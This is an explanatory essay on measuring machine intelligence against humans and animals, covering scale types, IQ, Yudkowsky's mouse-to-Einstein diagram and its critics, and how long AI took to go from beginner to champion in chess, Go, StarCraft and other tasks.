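# Measuring machine intelligence against exceptional humans and along a human-to-animal scale

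## What it takes to put minds on a scale

People who study or write about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with living minds. Some place AI systems on a line that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee and an average person to Albert Einstein. Others predict that AI will match the best human experts or become superhuman, a term that is clear only when the speaker names the task and the people the system beats. These comparisons draw on psychology, animal research, game records and computer science. They also have practical uses, since governments and companies want to know which jobs a system could take over and what harm it could do.

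Comparing machines with humans and animals assumes that very different minds can share one scale. A good chess program, for example, beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, while a mouse finds food, avoids cats, remembers routes and raises young. Whether the program ranks above the mouse depends on what the scale measures and what kind of scale it is.

### Order, distance and ratio

The usual terms for kinds of scale come from the psychologist Stevens (1946). In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, he defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and he sorted scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing what they represent.

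An ordinal scale gives only order. An example is mineral hardness, which ranks a mineral above any it can scratch. Diamond is 10 on the Mohs scale and corundum is 9, but changing diamond's number to 50 would lose no information, because the order would stay the same. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the gap between 20 and 30. But the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. If one plank is twice as long as another in inches, it is also twice as long in centimetres.

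Different claims about AI require different kinds of scale. "The system now plays better than the champion" requires only a scale that ranks players. "It is halfway from a mouse to a human" requires one on which distances are meaningful, while "It is a thousand times smarter than a human" requires meaningful ratios, and therefore a zero point for intelligence.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal. He wrote that psychologists try to make them approximate interval scales and do not need to define zero intelligence. He tolerated averaging such scores because it often led to useful results, but he warned that the averages are inaccurate to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

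Statisticians have argued about this typology since it appeared. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of newer work in data analysis. Much of the dispute is about which statistical methods suit which data. Even so, the claim that one mind is a thousand times smarter than another still requires a scale with a unit and a zero.

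### Ranking people and describing what they can do

A score also needs something to refer to. During the Second World War, the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and interpreted each result by comparing it with those of earlier trainees. Such scores are norm-referenced, meaning that they give a person's position within a comparison group, called the reference group. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article by the education researcher James Popham, describes how Glaser later ran into the limits of this method while working on programmed instruction. Pupils worked through material in small steps, and the designers revised it until almost everyone learned it. Almost everyone then scored close to the maximum, so comparing pupils became pointless. In 1963 Glaser proposed criterion-referenced scores, which state what a person can do, regardless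 of what others can do.

If a pupil correctly spells 90 per cent of the words on a test sampled from a list of 250 hard words, the criterion-referenced interpretation is that the pupil has mastered about 90 per cent of the list. The norm-referenced interpretation could be that the pupil is at the 98th percentile in one group and the 30th in another. Since the same test allows both, "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced" are, strictly speaking, descriptions of how a score is interpreted, not of the test.

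Both kinds of score have a drawback when used for machines. A norm-referenced score stops being informative once the test-taker outperforms everyone in the reference group, much as Glaser's comparisons did when every pupil approached full marks. A criterion-referenced score avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how others perform. A system that multiplies two 40-digit numbers without error would do so even if no human had ever tried. But criterion-referenced scores for different abilities share no unit, so one can't be directly converted into another. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, contrast short-term memory, which a tester can score by counting the two-digit numbers a person remembers, with levels of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

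### IQ as a worked example

IQ is the most familiar norm-referenced score, and writers on AI borrow it freely. It began as a real quotient. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's age in years and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who passed the tasks typical of twelve-year-olds scored 200. Modern tests have dropped the division. The publisher gives the test to a large sample, ranks the raw scores, and stretches or squeezes the ranks until they fit a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. The formula is

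IQ = 100 + 15 × z

where z is a person's position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the mean. Someone who outscores 84 per cent of the sample has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115. Someone who outscores 97.7 per cent has a z of 2 and an IQ of 130. The number is a rank in another form, and one can turn it back into a rank:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score, on a bell curve |
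|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | about 1 in 8 billion |

The bell curve predicts fewer than one person in the world with an IQ above about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would lie 60 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve predicts roughly one person in 10^784. No population of that size exists, so the score has no defined meaning. In practice the limit is much lower. Test publishers usually sample a few thousand people, so a score of 160 depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the results of the people tested.

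Some writers use numbers far beyond this limit. In *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, a blogger imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* quotes the writer Tim Urban, who goes up to 12,952 and describes a system "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Urban says we have no word for such an IQ, but the scale has no such value either. According to the *Superintelligence* summary, Bostrom himself points out that even a machine with an enormous score might consist of special-purpose algorithms that solve intelligence-test questions and do little else.

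IQ scores are meaningful within the human range, the span from the weakest to the strongest human performance on a task, but they are not percentages. In an internet forum discussion about the width of that range, one participant asked how much better people four standard deviations above the median perform. Another mistakenly answered that they are 60 per cent better, and that people two standard deviations below are 30 per cent worse. The second participant had calculated these figures by adding multiples of 15 to 100 or subtracting them from it. The first replied that the 15 comes from the scoring procedure, and that nobody knows what percentage difference in underlying ability it represents.

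The correction is right, because the percentage depends on how publishers chose to scale the scores. If they had settled on a standard deviation of 24, the person with an IQ of 160 would have 196 for the same answers and would seem 96 per cent smarter than average. There would be no ratio to compute if they had set the mean at 0. An IQ of 0 is 6.7 standard deviations below the mean, which on a bell curve is the rank of the lowest scorer among some 76 billion people. It does not mark the absence of intelligence, contrary to what a participant in another thread argued by analogy with absolute zero.

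The reference group also changes over time. OpenStax's *Measures of Intelligence*, a textbook chapter, describes the Flynn effect, in which each generation scores significantly higher than the last. Publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they renew a test. If scores rise by the usual estimate of three points a decade, a machine that gave the same answers for thirty years would lose about nine IQ points.

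It is harder to settle whether a given difference in IQ means the same thing across the scale. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), from a company that sells an IQ test, follows the psychologist Arthur Jensen in treating IQ as an interval scale, on which the step from 80 to 90 equals the step from 110 to 120. It rejects ratio comparisons, so a person with an IQ of 125 is not 25 per cent smarter than one with an IQ of 100. Stevens was less sure about the intervals, and his 1959 classification, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores as ordinal and "standard scores", the family that includes IQ, as interval with a question mark.

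Alfred Binet, whose 1905 test is the ancestor of modern intelligence tests, denied that his scale measured intelligence. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, highlights Binet's remark that the scale yields "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for American use, underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell interprets it as an order whose steps differ in kind. For example, one prison may be more secure than another because it has a higher wall, and a third may be more secure still because it has better guards. The two steps have no common unit, so nobody can say which is larger.

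Michell admits that he has no direct evidence for part of this history, and most test designers reject his wider view that psychological attributes are not measurable as far as anyone knows. Binet's worry is more pressing, though, for comparisons across species or between people and machines than for comparisons within a classroom. The step from a mouse to a chimpanzee and the step from an average person to Einstein may well differ in kind. A line through all four would then show their order at most, and the distances between them would be arbitrary.

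### Ability profiles and dominance

One response is to replace the single number with an ability profile, a set of levels on separate abilities that are not averaged. Modern IQ tests already do this in part. According to OpenStax, a child who takes a Wechsler test, one of the most widely used kinds, receives a score on each of five indices as well as a full-scale IQ.

For people, the single figure loses less information than one might expect, because human abilities tend to be correlated. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in seemingly unrelated ones. Other kinds of mind need not follow this pattern, and a program's strength at chess is not evidence that it can hold a conversation.

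Suppose that three agents take three tests with scores from 0 to 100. The figures here are invented.

| | Chess | Finding hidden food by smell | Holding a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Adult person | 30 | 20 | 90 |

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In this table no agent dominates any other. The person beats the program at two tasks but loses at chess, and beats the mouse at two but loses at finding food. The program and the mouse each beat the other at one task. Dominance does rank some pairs, such as a chess program and an improved version that wins more games and is no worse at anything else. But once each of two agents beats the other at something, adding more tests cannot make either dominant.

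Ranking all three requires deciding how much each task counts. With equal weights, the person comes first with an average of 47, followed by the program with 33 and the mouse with 30. If chess counts for 60 per cent and the other tasks for 20 per cent each, the program leads with 60. If finding food counts for 60 per cent instead, the mouse leads with 54. Whether the chess program ranks above the mouse therefore depends on how much weight chess gets relative to finding food.

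An examiner who doesn't choose weights still applies them implicitly. If the examiner replaces the one smell test with three similar ones and averages all five results equally, smell again makes up 60 per cent of the total and the mouse again wins. Units also act as weights, since a task scored out of 1,000 will outweigh tasks scored out of 100. If the scores are only ordinal, their average has no fixed meaning. Even a formula meant to cover every possible agent has to set weights.

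Romero and colleagues make a related complaint about benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which developers test AI systems. Comparing a system with the "human average" on a benchmark hides how much performance varies across skills, tasks and people. The people tested are often just those who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. Romero and colleagues still want to keep humans as a reference, because comparing AI with people helps show which human tasks it can automate and informs the public about risks.

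### Why writers on AI risk want a scale anyway

Writers on AI risk give special importance to the human position on the scale. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom fears that a smarter competitor will outmatch humanity, and he points to the fate of gorillas alongside humans.

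Forecasters who take superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest) seriously want to know how far away it is and how much stronger than people it could become. Extrapolating a trend towards the human level requires steps of known size, and so at least an interval scale. The profile's claim that an AI might exceed the human brain "by many orders of magnitude" requires a ratio scale. Leaving aside the word "far", Good's definition requires only that the machine outperform every human at every intellectual activity, though later definitions of superintelligence differ on whom it must outperform.

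His argument requires even less, because only one of those activities, designing better machines, starts the explosion. A system could be better at that than the best human engineers and still be worse than a mouse at finding food.

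## The scale from mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, drew the best-known version of the line from mouse to Einstein. His essay *My Childhood Role Model*, published on 23 May 2008, contains two diagrams. One shows the scale he thinks people use in everyday life, with a "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. In the other, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end, with the last two close together, and the line continues to the right past all of them.

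Yudkowsky justifies this placement by arguing that human brains are similar. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them make only minor adjustments to the same design. The distance between them in what he calls the space of brain designs is therefore tiny. A chimpanzee's brain is much further from both, and he adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two humans apart.

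One early commenter pointed out that mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same argument the distance from a mouse to Einstein should be tiny too. A list of shared brain parts is not enough to determine where the large gaps are.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already objected to the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. He told Yudkowsky that it looked wrong and that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read science fiction since childhood and expected to find a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet, on the right. He conceded that fiction is not evidence. His other reasons concern the brain's inefficiency. Evolution shaped it for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and even with trillions of synapses firing, it struggles to multiply two three-digit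 numbers. If an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that worked steadily for 16 hours a day could have 5,760 of them a month, far more than any human has.

Neither diagram has a unit, and the dispute depends partly on which unit one supplies. Anna Salamon, another early commenter, distinguished between the design work a mind requires and what that mind can accomplish. The step from chimpanzee to human is far larger than any step between humans when measured by design work, because evolution took far longer to produce it. She found the answer less obvious when measuring accomplishments, especially if one compares differences rather than ratios. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as his critics thought. He pointed out that counting how often someone has invented general relativity could place Einstein arbitrarily far from everyone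 else. He wanted to measure the capacity behind the achievements. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum, he would achieve much less than the other despite having the same capacity.

The distance between Einstein and the village idiot may also depend on which ability is measured. The commenter bob unwin9 observed that both learned their native language without lessons, and that both understand other people's motives and the behaviour of everyday objects. They may differ much more in conscious reasoning.

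### Three claims about AI

Readers have used the diagram to support three claims. The first is that minds far more intelligent than Einstein are possible. The second is that engineers who had built an AI as capable as a dull person would need little extra effort to build one as capable as a brilliant person. The third is that AI will cross the human range very quickly.

Yudkowsky's essay makes only the claim about room above Einstein. He calls the distance in brain design tiny, but he is describing how similar two finished brains are, not how much work it would take to get from one to the other. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, treats the claims about effort and speed as a further inference that some people draw from the diagram.

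The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes the claim about speed most clearly in his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He imagines that AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. A forecaster who spaces the milestones evenly would expect AI to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. But if the diagram is right, Alexander writes, AI could for all we know match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

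Yudkowsky held a similar view, though he left it out of the essay. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted that at some point AI would improve enormously within weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

Some of the three claims could be true even if others are false. Intelligence far beyond Einstein's could be possible even if every step up to his level were hard. A step that requires little new design could take years if it needed expensive computers or long training.

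### Grace's broken rocket cars

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the inference that because human brains are so similar, it would be easy to engineer a machine from the level of the slowest people to that of the sharpest. Grace accepts that their brains are almost identical in design, but argues that the sharpest people may have a better copy of the same design.

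Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. Their owner is building a car from scratch and has not yet matched the slowest of them. Reaching two miles per hour would not mean that the home-made car would soon do hundreds. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, so a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon. Grace puts the first car ever to exceed two miles per hour something like two centuries away from a fast rocket car, because almost none of that design work has been done.

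Her second argument comes from genetics. Each generation of humans acquires new mutations, some of which harm the brain. Natural selection removes the harmful ones, and removes the more damaging ones faster. Over time, the population approaches a balance where mutations appear about as fast as selection removes them. People at that balance carry different harmful mutations, so they differ in intelligence. How much they differ depends on the mutation rate, the harm a typical mutation does and the strength of selection, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain.

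We are therefore equally likely to find clever and dull people with similar brains whether improving the brain is easy or hard, so finding them is not evidence for either view.

Grace allows that the human spread would be informative if the harm from a single mutation closely tracked the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. Knowing more about the causes of variation would also help. For example, according to AI Impacts, finding that people become much smarter when their brains spend more energy on thinking would suggest that scaling up a mind brings large gains.

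Grace also gives the more extreme example of a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the dead-human level long ago but did not then quickly reach the living-human level. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, the most important thing. Grace replied that this was her point, since clever and dull brains must also differ in important ways that don't show in their overall structure.

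The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any time is the best anyone has managed to build, and it would be strange to have a good design but only broken examples of it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, complicate her answer, because by 2025 the leading models and their weaker rivals had broadly the same architecture and training. One forum participant compared Meta's Llama 4 to the village idiot and OpenAI's GPT-5 to Einstein. A developer with a weak model may therefore be closer to having a flawed version of a good design than Grace expected. The developer with the best model is still in the position she described, with no better model to copy.

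### How much people differ

Grace's argument would hold even if people differed very little. AI Impacts separately claims that they differ a lot compared with the range of ability below them. People in a coma fail at almost any task, and AI Impacts suspects that others fill the whole range from there to world champion. It cites the physicist William Shockley, who found in 1957 that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. Programmers supposedly vary tenfold in productivity, though researchers dispute this.

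The people in these groups chose their field and were good enough to enter it, so the population as a whole probably varies more. But output is not the same as ability, and AI Impacts concedes that training, non-cognitive skills or a mixture of unrelated abilities could account for much of the difference in output. The Putnam result also depends on the questions, since fewer entrants would have scored zero on an easier exam.

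The psychologist David Wechsler, who created the Wechsler intelligence tests, collected figures in 1935 that seem to show the opposite. He compared the best person in a thousand with the worst on a broad set of human capacities that can be measured in real units, including running. The best was surprisingly often only two to three times as good. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who summarised the figures in an online discussion, concludes that the human range is narrow. He adds that most people can repeat only four or five digits backwards, and few differ from that by much, whereas trained memory artists can reach spans of hundreds and computers can store trillions.

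Gwern also suggests how such small differences could produce large ones. The number of papers a scientist publishes may depend on the product of intelligence, ideas and hard work. If each varies threefold, someone at the top of all three would publish 27 times as much as someone at the bottom. Shockley's tenfold differences would then be compatible with Wechsler's threefold ones. Neither Gwern nor anyone else in the discussion could explain why the basic range is so often two- to threefold, rather than tenfold or a hundredfold.

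The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. AI Impacts reports that the fastest runners are twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. This is close to Wechsler's range, yet AI Impacts counts it as evidence that people vary widely, because it compares the human range with the space below it, while Gwern compares it with the space above. Suppose the best human scores 100 on some task and 0 means no performance. If the best is twice as good as the worst, the worst scores 50, and humans take up half of the line between 0 and 100. With a threefold difference they take up two thirds, and with a tenfold difference 90 per cent. Even Wechsler's figures give humans a large part of the line up to the best human, but a tiny part of any line that ends at a planet-sized computer. His figures also leave out anyone rarer than one person in a thousand,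 which presumably includes Einstein.

Testing the diagram directly requires giving humans and animals the same task. A participant in another discussion found one such study after about ten minutes of searching, in which subjects had to pick the odd one out from a series of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The gap between the children and the best humans (622 trials) is slightly larger than the gap between the chimpanzees and the children (550). This is only weak evidence against the diagram, because it comes from a single task and young children are a poor substitute for the least able adults.

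### Mouse, chimpanzee and human in numbers

Alexander settled on the encephalization quotient (EQ) as a measure that covers all the species on the line. EQ is an animal's brain mass divided by the typical brain mass of a mammal of the same body size, so an average mammal scores 1. He gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5.

| Step | By difference | By ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 2 | 5 times |
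| Chimpanzee to human | 5 | 3 times |

The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human when measured as a ratio, but smaller when measured as a difference. Alexander didn't know which to use. One reader suggested logarithms, but another replied that subtracting logarithms amounts to comparing ratios.

Both comparisons are correct as statements about brains, because the quotient has a true zero. Which one also holds for intelligence depends on how intelligence grows with EQ. If each extra point of EQ brings the same gain in intelligence, humans are further from chimpanzees than chimpanzees are from mice, but if each doubling does, they are closer. Nobody knows whether either assumption is right. Even ranking animals' intelligence by EQ is doubtful, because dolphins, with an EQ of about 4, would rank above chimpanzees.

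EQ can't measure the gap between the village idiot and Einstein because it gives one figure for the whole human species, so Alexander used brain volume instead. In a sample of 46 adult European-American men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, which is 550 to 775 below the smallest of the men's brains. Alexander calls the two gaps about the same, but the second is larger, especially as a ratio. The largest of the men's brains is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, and the smallest is at least 2.1 times the size of a chimpanzee's. Alexander considers brain size a very weak proxy for intelligence and expects it to understate human variation, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient rather than smaller.

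### Why the human range might be wide

Alexander once found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing. He began to doubt it when he saw Grace's evidence that programs took decades to improve from the level of weak human players to that of excellent ones in games such as chess, and he considered several explanations.

The first explanation, from Grace, was mutations. Alexander accepted that they could make people differ, but he thought they left the main puzzle unsolved. The difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than that between an average person and Einstein, so machines should still cross the human range quickly.

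Perhaps chess makes poor use of the brain, and the range of human skill at it reflects how well people can redirect their brains rather than how powerful those brains are. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents let her use an expensive gaming computer only to play the building game *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it performs a couple of operations per second however fast the computer is. A weak chess player may likewise be using a tiny part of a powerful brain, and a strong player a larger part. Driving is evidence against this explanation, because it relies on recognising objects and steering around them, which brains evolved to do, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to Alexander to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

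Alexander also considered that machines may never have a human level at all. A self-driving car could have far better reflexes than any person but cope far worse with ice or with animals on the road, and its average performance could happen to fall within the human range. He was surprised that the average fell there so often. A reader gave the good answer that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, and not in tasks such as filling in spreadsheets.

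Alexander thought the best explanation was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even modest variation among humans is large. He invented a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far ahead of the chimpanzee, but most of this scale lies within the human range. A project that took five years to reach 20 would, at the same pace, need another 45 years to reach Einstein, including more than 37 to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Alexander compares humans to whales. Most of the variation in animal size is among whales, because once whales had a way of life in which great size was an advantage, they could evolve larger bodies quickly.

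Under this explanation, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross the human range in fields such as scientific planning, as it did in chess. But if evolution made humans so much more intelligent so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He admits that AI progress up to 2017 did not look like that, and that he prefers this explanation mainly because he can't think of another.

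### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, and partly blamed "youthful idealism". But he defended part of his view, saying that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, and that the gap made up less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that he had won a bet on the subject against his peers, apparently about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

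A forum discussion followed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One participant treated the statement as an overdue admission that the 2008 claim was wrong. Adam Scholl objected that the essay was about how much intelligence is possible in principle, and that nothing in recent years was relevant to that. The participant withdrew the criticism, but Yudkowsky replied that there was no need. He had meant that he was wrong about how long it would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, not about the space above Einstein.

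Participants disagreed about how serious the mistake was. Some thought a few years was short enough to support the diagram. One thought it was too early to judge, since language models had gone from barely reasoning to gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in about eight months. Others remembered that Yudkowsky and his colleagues used to speak of days, weeks or months, and that their predictions about the dangers of AI had relied on those short timescales.

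Two explanations for the slower crossing would leave the original argument mostly intact. The first is that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve many kinds of problem. More knowledge improves performance less than more intelligence would, so the models climb slowly, and small changes to a brain could still separate dull people from geniuses. The evidence for this is that models need far more examples than people do to learn. Another participant replied that game-playing programs also need far more practice than people, but their developers have had little reason to reduce it because a program can generate endless games against itself. The participant who proposed the explanation wondered whether intelligence might simply be knowledge of how to solve problems, in which case the explanation would fail.

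The other explanation is that language models learn by imitating human text. Developers can easily collect writing by ordinary people, and training on it quickly brings a model up to a roughly human level. Writing that would teach a model to think like a genius is much harder to find, so progress should slow beyond that level. A critic replied that no such slowdown was visible, since the length of the tasks that models could complete had grown at least as fast after GPT-4, a 2023 model, as before it.

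All of this assumes that a language model has a place on the line, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it probably doesn't. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and to mix brilliant answers with mistakes that few people would make. As with the chess program and the mouse, any overall ranking would depend on how much each task counts. They add that forecasting exponential growth in intelligence also requires such a ranking, because otherwise there is nothing to plot against time. Expertium, in *Let's stop making intelligence scale graphs with humans*, asks people to stop drawing and sharing these diagrams. Without a common line, one can still ask how long AI takes to get from the weakest human performance to the strongest, but only for one task at a time.

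## How long machines took to pass from beginner to champion

AI Impacts measured how long machines took to go from beginner to champion at several tasks, mostly in 2020. Its researchers looked up when a machine first did a task about as well as a human beginner and when one first matched the best people, then calculated the time between the two dates. Most of the intervals are decades long, although some readers of the mouse-to-Einstein diagram expect AI to cross the human range quickly.

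| Task | Machine at the lower level | Machine at the upper level | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, rated about 800 | 2006, rated 2902 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956, beats novices | 1994, draws with the world champion | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987, beats beginners | 2017, beats the top-ranked player | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998, beats new players | 2018, beats a strong professional | about 20 years |
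| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below eye specialists | 2016, level with eye specialists | about 20 years |
| ImageNet pictures | 2012, beats untrained people | 2015, beats a trained person | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800 rating points, a figure from a sentence in Wikipedia, and the human maximum at 2882, Magnus Carlsen's rating in 2014. A graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to give no source for it, puts the first complete chess program, from about 1957, near 800. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. The date when machines passed the human maximum is firmer. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts doesn't use that date because winning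 one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall.

The early dates for the other games are just as uncertain. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki, because early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. It ends with Chinook, which never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, in a match, but drew six games against him in 1994 and took the title when he withdrew with cancer.

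StarCraft is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its date for beginner-level play in the original game on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The upper date comes from the sequel, StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won by controlling its units faster and more precisely than any human could, and Korzekwa mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). DeepMind later limited the program to 22 actions every five seconds. It then outranked 99.8 per cent of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*.

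ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures. A program or person gets five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the untrained human level at the median error rate of five people (the researchers and some friends), which was 19 per cent. It sets the trained level at the 5.1 per cent error rate of one person who had practised on the categories. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3 per cent in 2012 to about 4.5 per cent in 2015.

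The first algorithm for detecting diabetic retinopathy was already better than a beginner. The disease damages the back of the eye, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, averaged the results of 14 eye specialists, who caught 82 per cent of diseased cases and correctly cleared 95 per cent of healthy ones. The first algorithm, in 1996, caught 88.4 per cent and cleared 83.5. Google's, in 2016, caught 97.5 and cleared 93.4. Johnson gives the interval as about ten years, though the dates are twenty years apart. Even the 2016 algorithm cleared slightly fewer healthy cases than the average specialist. Not all such programs reach this level outside the laboratory. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans.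 They caught between 51 and 86 per cent of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

### What an Elo rating measures

Chess has the best data of the six because players and programs have Elo ratings, numbers computed from game results. The difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

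For a beginner rated 800 who plays Carlsen at 2882, the rating difference d is −2,082. Since 10^(2,082/400) is about 160,000, the beginner should score about one point in 160,000 games. Nobody has played such a match, so this figure is extrapolated from smaller gaps on the assumption that every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

Grace dates superhuman Go by a similar chain of comparisons. In May 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. A version from October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. If the May version could win even 11 per cent of its games against Ke, the October version should win half of its games against him.

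Results do not always chain like this. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give a three-player example. The first player beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and the second almost always beats the third. Elo can still rate the second player above the first, because beating the third player almost every time raises a rating more than two narrow advantages do.

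Ratings are also relative to a pool of players. Adding 500 points to everybody in a pool would change no prediction, so a rating of 2,900 means little unless one knows who else is in the pool. The best players on one popular website have ratings above 3,100 in very fast games, even though they blunder more in those games than they do at 2,700 in slow tournament play. Human ratings come from games between humans, and engine ratings now come almost entirely from games between engines. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) therefore uses matches between people and computers up to 2006 and computer championships after that. It rates the program Stockfish at 3,547 in 2021, which is 665 points above Carlsen's best. By the formula, Carlsen would score about two points in a hundred games against it, but this figure is rough because few games connect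 the two pools.

This uncertainty hardly affects the 49-year figure. Thompson and colleagues find that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, so an error of 100 points in matching the two lists would move the crossing date by less than three years.

Treating Elo points as units of intelligence requires a stronger assumption, because the formula guarantees only that equal rating differences predict equal scores. A beginner may gain 200 points by no longer leaving pieces where the opponent can take them for free. A grandmaster needs something different to gain the same 200, and there is no common measure showing that the two improvements are equally large. Thompson and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power goes with 242 more points in chess and 246 in Go, so each further 242 points in chess takes ten times as much computation as the last.

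### From six tasks to general AI

These histories support Grace's view that the similarity between human brains is no reason to expect machines to pass quickly from beginner to champion. It is less clear how far the histories apply to general AI.

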